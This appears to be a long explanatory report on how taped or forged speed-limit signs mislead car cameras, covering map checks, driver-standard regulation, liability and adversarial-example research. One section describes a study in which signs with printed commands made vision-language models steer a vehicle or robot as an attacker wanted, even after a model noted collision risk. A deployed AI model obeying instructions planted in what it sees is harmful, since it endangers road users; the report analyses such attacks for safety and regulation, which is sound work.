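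A map can change the result in either direction. Suppose the map gives the right limit 99% of the time, shows 85 on a 35 road once in 1,000 times, and its errors are independent of the camera's.

| Where the camera reads 85 | Chance that the limit is 85 |
|---|---|
| Street of houses, no map | 1% |
| Same street, map says 35 | 0.01% |
| Same street, map says 85 | 91% |
| Highway of a kind where 1 in 10 has an 85 limit, no map | 99% |
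| Street of houses, sign taped so that the camera reads 85 in 58% of runs, no map | 0.002% |

The first and fourth rows have the same camera and the same digits, and differ only in the road. A careful driver takes the road into account without doing any arithmetic, and a system can too if it knows what kind of road it is on.

It should not simply throw the 85 away. The reading has raised the chance of an 85 limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, which is a good reason to check a map or look for the next sign. But it is a poor reason to accelerate, because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that wrongly speeding up to 85 is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly staying at 35. Speeding up is then worthwhile only if the chance p that the limit is 85 satisfies

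p × 1 > (1 − p) × 1,000, so p > 99.9%

Even a map that matches the camera's reading doesn't meet that threshold on the street of houses, so the car should hold its current speed and leave any increase to the driver. The car needs much less evidence to act on a reading of 25 on the same street. Roadworks and school zones make lower limits common, and slowing down unnecessarily does little harm if the car does it gently enough for the traffic behind.

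The last row of the table shows that an attacker's tape raises the camera's error rate at that sign from 0.1% to 58%, which is 580 times as high. The system has no information about which signs are taped, and the attack barely changes its average error rate. If one in 1,000 of the 35 signs were taped, the camera would misread 0.16% of them, and an 85 reading would still be right about 0.6% of the time. But the attacker chooses where the errors happen, and the same tape can mislead every passing car with that camera. A manufacturer's error rate of 1 in 1,000 on clean signs therefore doesn't measure the risk at a taped one.

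### Whether maps catch misreadings in cars on sale

Engineers have long wanted to combine cameras with maps. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) describes a camera system that misclassified about 1% of signs and missed about 10%. Its developers had begun to add speed limits from navigation maps, which would help when another vehicle blocked the view of a sign. The camera would supply temporary limits missing from the map, so a car can't always rely on the map when the two disagree.

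It is unclear how many cars check the signs they read against a map. Wang and colleagues surveyed the 15 best-selling brands in the United States and found that at least 13 offered sign reading. For 12 of the 13, the websites and manuals mentioned only the camera. This is weak evidence that the cars do not use maps, since a manual may leave out such details. Map checks also can't explain why most attacks on the parking roof failed, because no map contained those temporary signs.

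Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three car models a little over 4,500 miles on public roads to test intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current limit. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, these systems use a camera, satellite navigation, map data or some combination. European approval rules require the system to show the correct limit over 90% of the distance driven. Thatcham also counted how often the display was correct when the limit changed.

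| Car | Correct, by distance | Correct, by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The cars also displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, none of which is a legal limit in the United Kingdom, so any checks the cars had failed to catch these errors. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* suggests programming cars to reject limits that the country does not use. That would be easy and would prevent a 100 mph reading in the United Kingdom, but not an 85 mph reading in a country where some roads have that limit.

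Indirect evidence suggests that maps help. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was worse. He also said that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually within 10 mph, while the BMW's errors were much larger. The BMW was right more often, but when a car's cruise control follows the displayed limit, the size of the errors matters as well as their frequency.

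Newer cars still make mistakes. In *A new benchmark for vehicle safety*, the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP reports that a BMW iX3 identified 86% of sign changes correctly on a 2,000 km trial through four countries. Neither this figure nor Thatcham's shows how often a map corrected the camera. The errors include signs that the car missed altogether, and nothing suggests that anyone had altered the signs. To test the map's effect directly, researchers could alter a 35 sign with tape on a closed road whose limit is in the car's map, then drive past it with the map data switched on and off. No such test on a car on sale seems to have been published.

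Mobileye has described stronger checks. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, Ismail (2026) reports a representative's statement that the company combines several AI models with safety guardrails. Ismail also writes that the company's mapping would give less weight to a sign that seems new and that other vehicles have not followed. That should work well against tape on an old sign, because many earlier cars would have passed it at around 35. The company gave no test results. Mobileye also uses a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar to decide whether to brake, but that would not correct a misread speed limit.

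### Choosing a speed, reaching it and overriding it

The harm a false 85 can do depends on which function uses it. A display that only informs the driver will fail to warn someone who is speeding. A speed limiter will allow the car to go faster than it should, but the driver still has to press the accelerator. Cruise control will accelerate without any further action by the driver.

A confirmation step can stop the error before that happens. Euro NCAP's test protocol *Vehicle Assistance* (2025) covers cruise control that takes its speed from the detected limit "with or without driver confirmation". With confirmation, the 85 remains a suggestion until the driver accepts it. A manufacturer could require confirmation only for increases, so that the car would slow for a lower limit by itself. Some drivers would no doubt press the button out of habit, so this step should be combined with a map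 check.

Once the cruise control has the wrong target, a slower car ahead will hold it back. On an empty road, the driver's margin depends on how quickly the car gains speed. At an assumed 1.5 metres per second squared, it would go from 35 to 50 mph in about 4.5 seconds and reach 85 in 15 seconds, after about 400 metres. The NIST formula, with a one-second reaction on dry asphalt, gives these stopping distances:

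- at 35 mph, 33 metres
- at 50 mph, 57 metres
- at 85 mph, 138 metres

McAfee's tester braked at about 50 mph. A driver who does the same avoids most of the danger, but by then needs 24 metres more to stop than before the misreading. Capping the car's acceleration towards a newly read speed limit would give the driver more time to notice the error.

The driver is the last safeguard. AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, says drivers must stay fully engaged while a system steers and controls speed. Thatcham's findings suggest one way this safeguard can fail. Al-Ani says that people switch speed assistance off because it makes too many mistakes, which protects them from a false 85 but also means they miss correct warnings. When an automated driving system carries only passengers, there is no driver to override it, so the earlier steps have to catch the error.

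### Words that the machine reads correctly and obeys

Even where people misread the taped sign, the action that follows may still be one a careful driver would take. A machine can also read a sign as people do and then do something no careful driver would. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* with vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. Some researchers use these models to plan what a vehicle does.

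In the driving test, a system called DriveLM used OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer questions about pictures from six cameras and then chose an action, such as braking or turning. The researchers added signs with printed commands to the pictures. The model chose the action the attacker wanted in 81.8% of tests. With a smaller model that anyone can download, the figure was 54.7%.

The team also tested printed signs with a small robotic vehicle in a hallway, where a second vehicle blocked its way. GPT-4o told it to move forward in 4.3% of cases without a sign and 87.8% with a sign on the second vehicle. In one answer, the model wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as a reason to proceed.

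The pictures and the robot do not show that any production car is affected. A source at a self-driving company told Ismail that vision-language models do not yet control a production car by themselves. Mobileye's representative said that such an attack would matter only to a system that relied entirely on one model of this type for sensing and control. Both statements are plausible, but neither is supported by a test.

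Burbano and colleagues did not ask people what they would do, but we can safely assume that a careful driver who read a printed order to go ahead would still wait for pedestrians on the crossing. The source who spoke to Ismail pointed out that all driving depends on trusting the surroundings, and that some people could be fooled too. That is most plausible where drivers expect instructions from strangers, as at roadworks, and much less plausible when people are visibly in the way. The model read the words correctly, so a manufacturer could not defend it by arguing that a person would have misread the sign, and would have to show that a careful driver would have obeyed it.

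## Comparing the vehicle with a careful and competent driver

A manufacturer that says a careful driver would have done the same is appealing to a standard that courts already apply to people. The Department for Transport notes in *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* that "careful and competent" is the legal benchmark for human driving in Great Britain. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, people commit careless driving if they fall below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The standard concerns how people ought to drive, so showing that many others make the same mistake is not a defence.

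A court applying the careful and competent driver standard also considers what the particular driver knew. Someone who has lived on a street for ten years and knows its limit could hardly rely on a forged 85 sign, even if a visitor could. By analogy, a car that has the correct limit in its map is more like the resident than the visitor. British courts apply this rule to people, not software, so it doesn't determine how cars should be judged, but it is a good reason to ask a manufacturer which driver it is comparing its car with.

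### The benchmark in rules for automated vehicles

Regulators also apply the comparison to automated driving systems. The rules below do not cover driver assistance, such as the cruise control in McAfee's test.

| Rule | Required level | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | Avoid collisions that a modelled competent and careful driver could avoid | In force since 2021 |
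| Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in Great Britain | "Equivalent to, or higher than" careful and competent drivers | Safety principles still in draft |
| UN rules on automated driving systems in general | "At least" the level of a competent and careful driver | Adopted, expected in force in January 2027 |

Regulation 157, the narrowest, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without the driver having to watch. These systems must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation's guidance uses a model of a driver to decide which are preventable.

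The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* leaves the details to a statement of safety principles. The transport secretary must prepare the statement and cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves it. The department published a draft in June 2026, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation closes on 9 September and the final statement should reach Parliament in 2027.

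The draft sets a minimum standard of being "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers and lists ten principles about behaviour. One is that a vehicle should comply with both speed limits and signage, but the draft gives neither priority when a forged sign makes them conflict. Another requires any people a manufacturer uses for comparison to be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules.

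The UN rules are further along. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in the Korea Herald, describes two votes on identical texts on 24 June 2026. In one, more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted unanimously for the rules, which will let a vehicle approved in one of those countries be sold in the others. In the other, 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, added the text to a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that follows vehicle regulation, lists the 1958 version as UN Regulation No. 185 and the other as Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

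The American vote did not create American law. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that after a vote, each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of such a regulation, and can notify the UN forum if it finds that it cannot.

UN News (2026) paraphrases the UN standard as matching or exceeding "a competent human driver", leaving out the word "careful". The omission matters when citing these rules, because a skilled driver who glances at a sign and guesses may be competent but is not careful.

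Even the full wording leaves much undecided. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* records a March 2026 meeting at which Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on manufacturers' safety management, safety cases and on-road monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed text that would let a manufacturer compare its system with a reference driver, a set of good driving behaviours, or both, as long as it explains its choice. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard using different ideas of a careful driver. Officials were still revising the guidance in the autumn of 2026.

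### Turning a careful driver into numbers

Regulation 157 models the careful and competent driver as a sequence of delays. Once a nearby car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Deceleration then rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose the car in front changes lane and reveals a stopped vehicle, and the modelled driver is doing 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second. From the start of the evaluation, the car travels

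- before braking begins: 16.7 × (0.4 + 0.75) = 19.2 m
- while the braking force builds: 9.5 m
- under full braking, from 14.4 m/s: 14.4² / (2 × 7.6) = 13.6 m

The modelled driver needs about 42 metres to stop. If the stopped vehicle is 50 metres away, the modelled driver avoids it, so an automated system should too. A modelled driver who reacted half a second later would need nearly 51 metres, and the same collision would count as unpreventable. More crashes count as unpreventable when the reference driver is slower, so the choice of delays is a decision about safety policy as well as a description of people.

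Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared the models in Regulation 157 with human drivers' responses and questioned whether the models should be called competent and careful. If a model brakes later than careful people do, a type-approval authority that relies on it will excuse collisions that those people would have avoided.

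Waymo, the American robotaxi company, uses a more demanding reference driver called NIEON, which is never impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2022) simulated this driver in conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes. In the 16 conflicts where it had to respond to another road user's mistake, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's own system avoided 75%. The difference is only two crashes, and the company was testing its own product. Still, because NIEON is always attentive, Waymo can't excuse its system's failures by saying that real drivers get tired or look away.

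The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as driving skill, which shows best in critical situations. An overly careful driver can hold up traffic, and a less skilled driver makes a poor reference. The survey also covers models that imitate human errors. These are useful for simulating realistic traffic, but a manufacturer that used one as its reference would include those errors in the standard for its vehicle.

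The models in Regulation 157 and at Waymo both start from a hazard that the driver has to react to. Neither includes the chance that an attentive person mistakes a 3 for an 8, so a manufacturer cannot cite them to show that people would misread a taped sign. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises simulation tests more generally for concentrating on avoiding collisions. A car doing 85 on an empty residential street could pass such a test because it hits nobody. The paper proposes judging whether the driving was careful and competent in each scenario and overall, and continuing to do so after the vehicle goes on sale.

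### Judging one crash at a time

All these standards leave it unclear whether a vehicle must match a careful driver in every situation or only overall. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, call for making the comparison crash by crash. They argue that a fleet's crash totals are a useful long-term measure of safety but give weak support to early deployment decisions. A fleet can cause fewer deaths in total and still shift risk onto vulnerable people.

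One proposal is to ask, for each loss that an automated vehicle causes, what an attentive, unimpaired and reasonable driver would have done. If the vehicle did as much to reduce the risk as that driver would have, its driving would create no liability. If it did less, the law should treat its driving as it would treat a negligent person's.

Suppose a driverless car reads 85 on a taped speed limit sign, speeds up between parked cars and hits a pedestrian. Under this proposal, the manufacturer could not avoid liability by showing that a person might also have misread the sign, because a reasonable driver who read 85 would still have seen the houses and not sped up. The court would judge only the driving, so it would not need to examine the neural network.

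One objection is that a company whose cars crash half as often as people would still pay for each crash a person would have avoided, and might delay a product that saves lives. Koopman and Widen could reply that the law already treats people this way, since a driver with thirty clean years is still liable for running a red light. This reply is stronger for compensation than for deployment, where a regulator has good reason to care about the total number of crashes.

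The proposal could also be too lenient. If no reasonable driver could have spotted a black car across an unlit road, it would excuse a vehicle whose radar had detected the car and whose software had ignored it. A product defect claim might still succeed in such a case. The proposal is also hard to apply, because someone has to establish what a reasonable driver would have read on an altered sign. Without a reading test, each side will rely on its own expert's interpretation of a photograph.

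### A ceiling or a floor

People who use the careful and competent driver as a benchmark tend to disagree about whether meeting it is enough. Some would excuse any error that a careful driver might also make. Others treat the benchmark as a minimum and would let regulators ask for more where a machine can do more.

In its reply to McAfee, Mobileye treated the careful and competent driver as the highest standard a vehicle must meet, at least for reading signs. The company argued that there had been no adversarial attack because the sign could also have confused a person. Koopman and Widen's proposal has the same effect on liability for driving, though they compare the whole driving response and not only perception. Few people defend this ceiling as a general principle, and its supporters usually argue against any higher standard instead.

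Industry respondents to the British consultation argued that a standard above careful and competent driving was undefined and could not be measured. The government added that a higher standard might go beyond the international rules and delay deployment and its safety benefits. One respondent worried that people would drive more aggressively around overcautious vehicles.

The measurement argument also counts against the careful-driver benchmark. The same consultation found no clear definition of "careful and competent", and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complained that the UN comparison "lacks objective measurement criteria". If nobody can measure the benchmark, a manufacturer cannot show that its car has met it. The delay argument is better, but it concerns the conditions for putting a vehicle on the road at all. A regulator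 could authorise a vehicle at the careful driver's level and still require the manufacturer to fix a known and cheaply preventable error.

Fairness is probably the best argument for the ceiling. A person who believes a perfect forgery has not been careless, and it seems odd to blame a machine for the same belief. This argument applies when the vehicle had no other information, for example on a new road missing from every map, but not when it ignored the correct speed limit in its map.

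The wording of the legal texts, which includes "at least", "or higher" and "minimum", favours treating the careful and competent driver as a minimum standard. Under the draft global regulation that the Alliance quoted, an automated system's driving also "shall not cause collisions" and must comply with traffic rules, with no exception for errors that people share. The Alliance objected to both requirements as absolute and wanted a test of unreasonable risk instead.

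Some would also raise the minimum standard. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wants the acceptance criteria for automated driving set above the safety level shown by recent accident data for the same service or area. Those data include drunk and distracted drivers, so a standard above them could still be below that of a careful driver. Ryan Abbott, a law professor, went further in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), arguing that once machines become safer than people, both should be held to the machine's standard of care. The Law Commissions consulted on three possible British standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and anything safer than the average driver. Their joint report includes a section headed "All three standards too low".

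Maps and extra sensors are a better reason than tirelessness to require a vehicle to do more than a careful driver can. A car can store the speed limit of every road in a country, which no driver can remember. Supporters of a higher minimum standard usually point out that machines never tire, but a careful driver is already alert, so tirelessness is only a reason to expect a machine to beat the average driver.

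If a regulator judges a car by the equipment it carries, a manufacturer can lower the standard it must meet by leaving out the map or the radar, while one that fits more equipment faces a harder test. The regulator can avoid this by requiring a behaviour, such as not accelerating in response to a single implausible sign, and letting the manufacturer choose how to achieve it.

A workable position is that the car's mistake can be excused if a person would also have misread the altered sign, unless a reasonably designed car should have corrected the mistake using other available information, such as a stored speed limit or the sight of a row of houses.

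### The same mistake in a thousand cars

Whichever reading a judge prefers, a manufacturer may still claim too much from the fact that someone misread the sign. Let h be the share of careful drivers who misread it and b the share of those who then act on the misreading. Let m and a be the same shares for the vehicles. Three claims that sound alike are then quite different:

- a person could be fooled: h > 0
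- people are fooled as often: h ≥ m
- people do the wrong thing as often: h × b ≥ m × a

One mistaken driver is enough to prove the top line. The bottom line is the one that bears on safety.

Suppose 1,000 people drive past an altered 35 speed limit sign. If 2% of them misread it as 85, and one in ten of those acts on the misreading, then 20 drivers misread the sign and 2 of them speed. These figures for human drivers are invented. If the vehicles were instead all automated cars running the same software, and the sign fooled that software every time, all 1,000 would speed, even though the sign could fool a person too.

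| 1,000 passing vehicles | Misread the sign | Speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, 2% misread, one in ten acts on it | 20 | 2 |
| Human drivers, all misread, one in ten acts on it | 1,000 | 100 |
| Identical cars, fooled on 58% of passes, all act on it | 580 | 580 |
| Identical cars, always fooled, all act on it | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The 58% is the rate at which McAfee's tape worked. The row covers the case where no driver intervenes and no later check stops the car. In that case, the cars do worse than the people even if every person misreads the sign. To defend the cars, a manufacturer would have to show that far more than one person in ten would go on to accelerate.

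Actual traffic is mixed. If only 50 of the 1,000 vehicles run the vulnerable software and the other 950 have human drivers, about 52 vehicles speed:

50 × 1 + 950 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 51.9

That is still 26 times as many as with human drivers alone. The extra speeders are also harder to contain when most cars share the software, because the car in front slows a speeding one only if it has not made the same mistake.

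An average error rate does not show this clustering. Suppose vandals alter 500 signs in different ways, and 1,000 vehicles pass each one. With human drivers, 2 vehicles speed at each sign, or 1,000 in all. Suppose the software is immune to 499 of the alterations and always falls for the remaining one. Then 1,000 automated cars also speed, so both groups have an error rate of 0.2%, but all the cars' errors happen at one sign. An attacker who finds out which alteration works can copy it onto the other 499 signs, and all 500,000 passing cars will speed. Human drivers would not all make the same mistake, because their errors depend on their eyesight, their attention and what they expect.

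A good overall safety record does not show how a fleet would respond to an alteration that nobody has yet tried on it. The British consultation cites Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. This is substantial evidence that the fleet is safer than ordinary drivers in the conditions it encountered.

Shared software does have an advantage, because one correction can reach every car. Suppose the forged sign stands for 30 days and 1,000 vehicles pass it each day. Human drivers, who each judge the sign for themselves, would produce 2 speeding vehicles a day, or 60 in total. If the operator of an automated fleet notices after 50 cars and tells the rest to ignore the sign, the fleet does slightly better over the month, although all 50 errors occur on about the first morning. A company can fairly use this argument if it can show how quickly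 it detects such errors. A car that reads the limit as 85 will not report a fault, so the company needs another way to detect the error, such as a stored limit of 35 or a stream of other vehicles passing the sign at 35.

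## Deciding between safety defect, security vulnerability and vandalism

When a company finds that its cars misread a particular sign, it has to decide who should handle the problem. Safety engineers handle defects, which are weaknesses that make a vehicle unreasonably dangerous. A security team handles vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that someone can exploit on purpose. The police and the road authority handle vandalism, and the road authority has to replace the sign.

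Putting a strip of tape on a sign can be vandalism and also reveal both a safety defect and a security vulnerability. "Defect" describes what the vehicle does, "vulnerability" describes whether an attacker can cause it, and "vandalism" describes what someone did to the sign. A manufacturer that calls a finding vandalism may be right about the sign and still need to repair the car.

### Knocking the sign over

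The most persuasive case for setting these findings aside comes from machine learning researchers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubted that anyone who wanted to cause a crash at a stop sign would bother with a carefully designed sticker. Stickers like those of Eykholt and colleagues take effort and expertise to make, and they may not work on a deployed car. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning can cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it over. Knocking it over works against every camera, in any light and from any angle.

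A camera that reports no stop sign when the sign is lying in the grass hasn't made a mistake. Most research on attacks counts an attack as successful only when the model gives a wrong label. Gilmer and colleagues point out that focusing on wrong labels may miss what matters for security if an attacker has an easier method that doesn't require one.

Defending against delicate alterations also has a price, because many defended models do worse on ordinary images. Suppose a defence costs c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains g points on attacked ones, and that a share q of all images has been attacked. The defence pays off if

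q × g > (1 − q) × c, so q > c / (c + g)

With a loss of 1 point and a gain of 13, q must exceed 1/14, or 7.1%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended image classifier had this threshold. It is implausible that one road sign in 14 carries an adversarial sticker.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed in the paper with part of this reasoning. He wrote that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether many models share them and whether an attacker can repeat them. The calculation treats every error as equally serious and spreads the attacks evenly over the images, but an attacker can choose which intersection to target.

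A manufacturer is also responsible for how its cars respond to a knocked-over sign. Signs blow over in storms, some intersections that ought to have a stop sign have none, and people wear T-shirts with speed limits printed on them. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that designers of self-driving cars must build control systems that can safely handle errors in sign detection, whether or not anyone attacks them. A manufacturer can't dismiss stickers on the grounds that a vandal could simply remove the sign, and then deny responsibility for missing signs too. Cars that can't cope with a missing stop sign have a more serious problem than stickers, and cars that can will probably cope with a sign that stickers have hidden from the camera.

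A car that can cope with missing signs may still not cope with false ones, though. If a sign has fallen, a cautious car can slow down. But if the car reads a 35 sign as 85, it needs some reason to doubt that number, whether people see 35 or 85 on the sign.

### Five kinds of attacker freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks into five categories by what the attacker is free to do. Their examples come from spam, malware, pirated video and face recognition. The table applies the categories to a 35 mph sign.

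| Attacker's freedom | Example on the road | Can careful observers misread it? |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A change to the board that nobody can detect, even beside the original | No |
| Content-preserving change | Tape or stickers that leave the 35 readable | No, by definition |
| Non-suspicious input | A well-made board that reads 85 | Yes |
| Content-constrained input | A billboard that must carry a certain advertisement and also makes the camera report a sign | Possibly |
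| Unconstrained input | A bag over the sign, or a crude 85 on cardboard | Possibly |

A person and a machine cannot share a misreading in the top two rows, because there the person still sees 35. Shared misreadings fit best among the non-suspicious inputs, where the attacker only has to produce something that looks like a real sign. Nobody has run the reading test that would show whether McAfee's tape belongs in the second row or the third.

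An attacker who is free to mislead people as well as the car has more options than one who must leave the sign readable, so the attack is usually easier to carry out. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that could be attacked only with a change people couldn't detect, and found none. A less noticeable change might last longer or be easier to deny, but the attacker didn't need it. A manufacturer that defends its cars only against alterations that leave the sign readable to people is assuming that attackers will limit themselves to such alterations, though they have no need to.

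An attacker would sometimes prefer to fool people as well as the machine. At a checkpoint with both a face recognition system and a guard, Gilmer and colleagues expect an intruder to choose a good prosthetic disguise over patterned glasses that fool only the machine. A driver using driver assistance is in the same position as the guard, so someone who wants the car to speed has a better chance if the driver also reads the sign as 85 and does not brake. When a car drives itself, no driver is checking the road, so the attacker only needs to fool the machine.

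### How visible alterations became the main concern

In 2017 it was unclear whether altered signs could fool a car's software. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered stop signs, photographed them from two distances and tested them on YOLO, a popular object detector. With one of their three attack methods, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the clean ones at half a metre. At 1.5 metres it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack had almost no effect. They then fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball, but only in two frames, and they concluded that a majority vote over successive frames would protect a car.

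The result at 1.5 metres is weaker than it looks, since YOLO also missed nearly three quarters of the clean signs. But the point about distance was good, and it applied to the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues published soon afterwards and tested on pictures cropped to the sign. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster RCNN, on the other team's photographs and videos. Both detectors found the stickered signs about as well as real ones. The critics claimed only that nobody had yet shown detectors to be vulnerable, not that they were immune. They also saw little point in swapping a stop sign for a yield sign and then complaining about the label, which is an early form of the argument against counting misreadings that people would share.

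That position lasted about two months. In December, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, presented new stickers with which YOLO detected a stop sign only when the camera was close, probably too late for a car to brake. The stickers also fooled Faster RCNN in many frames, although the team had not designed them for it. The critics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), reversed their own finding the same month. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they built a stop sign that Faster RCNN missed in a drive-by video. All three of their designs worked when pasted digitally into videos. As real objects, two of them fooled the detector only occasionally, and the most effective one had the most extreme pattern.

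*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports that a poster covering a whole stop sign hid it from YOLO in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, while two rectangular stickers hid it in 85.0% and 63.5%. A majority vote over frames like these would often miss the sign. The paper also describes a sticker intended to make the detector report stop signs that are not there.

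Both sides thus came to agree that printed objects can fool detectors, and that the changes have to be large. *ShapeShifter* (2018), which describes another attack on Faster RCNN, calls its alterations overt. It says a person would probably notice them but probably not be fooled. No reading test supports this claim, though it is a reasonable guess for a stop sign.

If the alterations that work on the road are visible, a defence against invisible ones has little to do with road safety. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, reached this conclusion for a different reason. He argues that nobody can watch every input to a system that runs at scale, and that an attacker can wait until no one is looking. Researchers therefore can't justify requiring an altered sign to be imperceptible by assuming that someone would notice and report a visible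 change. He holds that errors from visible changes are as important as errors from invisible ones, and perhaps more common.

Borji also addresses the argument that human vision has blind spots too, as visual illusions show. He answers that illusions take skill to make, while software can find an adversarial example for many images in a single step. This is a fair reply about vision in general but a poor one about digits, since making a 3 look like an 8 takes only some tape. His broader definition of an adversarial example also excludes misreadings that people share with machines. It covers any change, however visible, that leaves the correct answer the same, and he lets experts or measurement decide what is correct. An altered number that experts also read as 85 would not qualify, although his point about the absence of a watchman applies to it just as well.

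### What an attacker gains by fooling only the machine

An attacker can choose between a sign that misleads cameras and one that misleads everybody. The choice affects how many vehicles pass the sign before someone repairs it. If N vehicles pass each day, a share s of them is susceptible, and the sign stays up for D days, then

vehicles exposed = N × s × D

A sign that fools everyone affects all traffic (s = 1). Suppose the road authority replaces such a sign after one day. An alteration that fools only machines and affects 2% of traffic would have to stay up for 50 days to expose as many vehicles. If half the traffic used the vulnerable camera, it would take two days. Machine-only attacks are therefore a poor choice for a vandal who wants to cause harm today, but they become a better one as more cars share the same software.

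The figure for the shared sign depends on prompt reporting, which a real case gives reason to doubt. On the night of 7 February 1996, three men drove into an intersection in Hillsborough County, Florida, and a truck with the right of way hit their car and killed them. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, police said the stop sign was lying out of sight beside the road. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reports that a jury held three young people responsible for pulling it out of the ground days earlier. If the jury was right about the date, drivers had been passing the intersection for days without anyone restoring the sign.

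A convincing forgery can be as easy to overlook as a missing sign, since the drivers it misleads have no reason to complain. Local people may notice that the limit has changed. An 85 on a street of houses would draw attention quickly, but a 45 in place of a 35 might not. The common assumption that a sign which fools people will soon come down therefore holds for absurd forgeries but is doubtful for plausible ones. Anyone can see tape that leaves the 35 readable, but few would think it worth reporting to the road authority.

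An attacker can select victims only if the attack doesn't fool everyone. McAfee's tape misled one generation of camera and apparently not the next, so a person who put it up would be aiming at particular cars. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking*, discussed below, describes a hypothetical case in which an engineer at a driverless car company finds a way of defacing stop signs that makes the cars speed up. The company's founder takes his own fleet off the road and defaces the signs near a competitor's plant. If the defaced signs fooled everybody, he would also endanger himself and his customers.

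The attacker's remaining advantage is being able to repeat the attack, which supports Goodfellow's dissent. An attacker can copy a pattern that works, as with the 500 signs in the previous section. A forged 85 is just as easy to copy, but it would make far fewer human drivers speed.

A misreading shared by cameras and people is still dangerous. It puts every road user at risk, including those in cars without a camera, and it removes the driver as a safeguard. A road authority should worry more about the forged sign, but the manufacturer has more reason to worry about the tape, because nobody else can discover that its cameras misread a sign that looks fine to people.

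### How the vehicle standards divide the work

Carmakers work with separate standards for safety and security, and an altered sign is hard to classify under either. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise although nothing in the vehicle has broken. A typical case is a camera that works as designed but mistakes a dirty 3 for an 8. The standard's term for whatever causes such behaviour is a "triggering condition". Manufacturers are supposed to look for these conditions, both known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

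ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and feature abuse, meaning deliberate action that clearly violates the intended use of the system. The feature abuse exclusion concerns people who misuse their own car, such as a driver who defeats the check for hands on the wheel, so it does not apply to a roadside vandal, who is not using the car. The standard does cover influences from the vehicle's surroundings, including passive infrastructure such as signs.

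ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity engineering for the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Manufacturers list what needs protection, describe how an attacker might compromise it, and rate both the harm and the feasibility of the attack. One method rates feasibility by the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. Taping a sign scores as very feasible on all five counts because it takes a minute, anyone can do it, McAfee has published the method, the sign stands by a public road, and the only equipment needed is tape. Before the publication, the same attack required a research team with access to the cars. Publishing an attack can therefore sharply raise a vulnerability's rating without any change to the vehicle.

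The standard does not settle whether tape on a sign counts as an attack on the vehicle's electronics. One engineer could say the attacker has corrupted the speed limit data inside the car, while another could say the data are intact because the camera has correctly passed on an image of a misleading sign.

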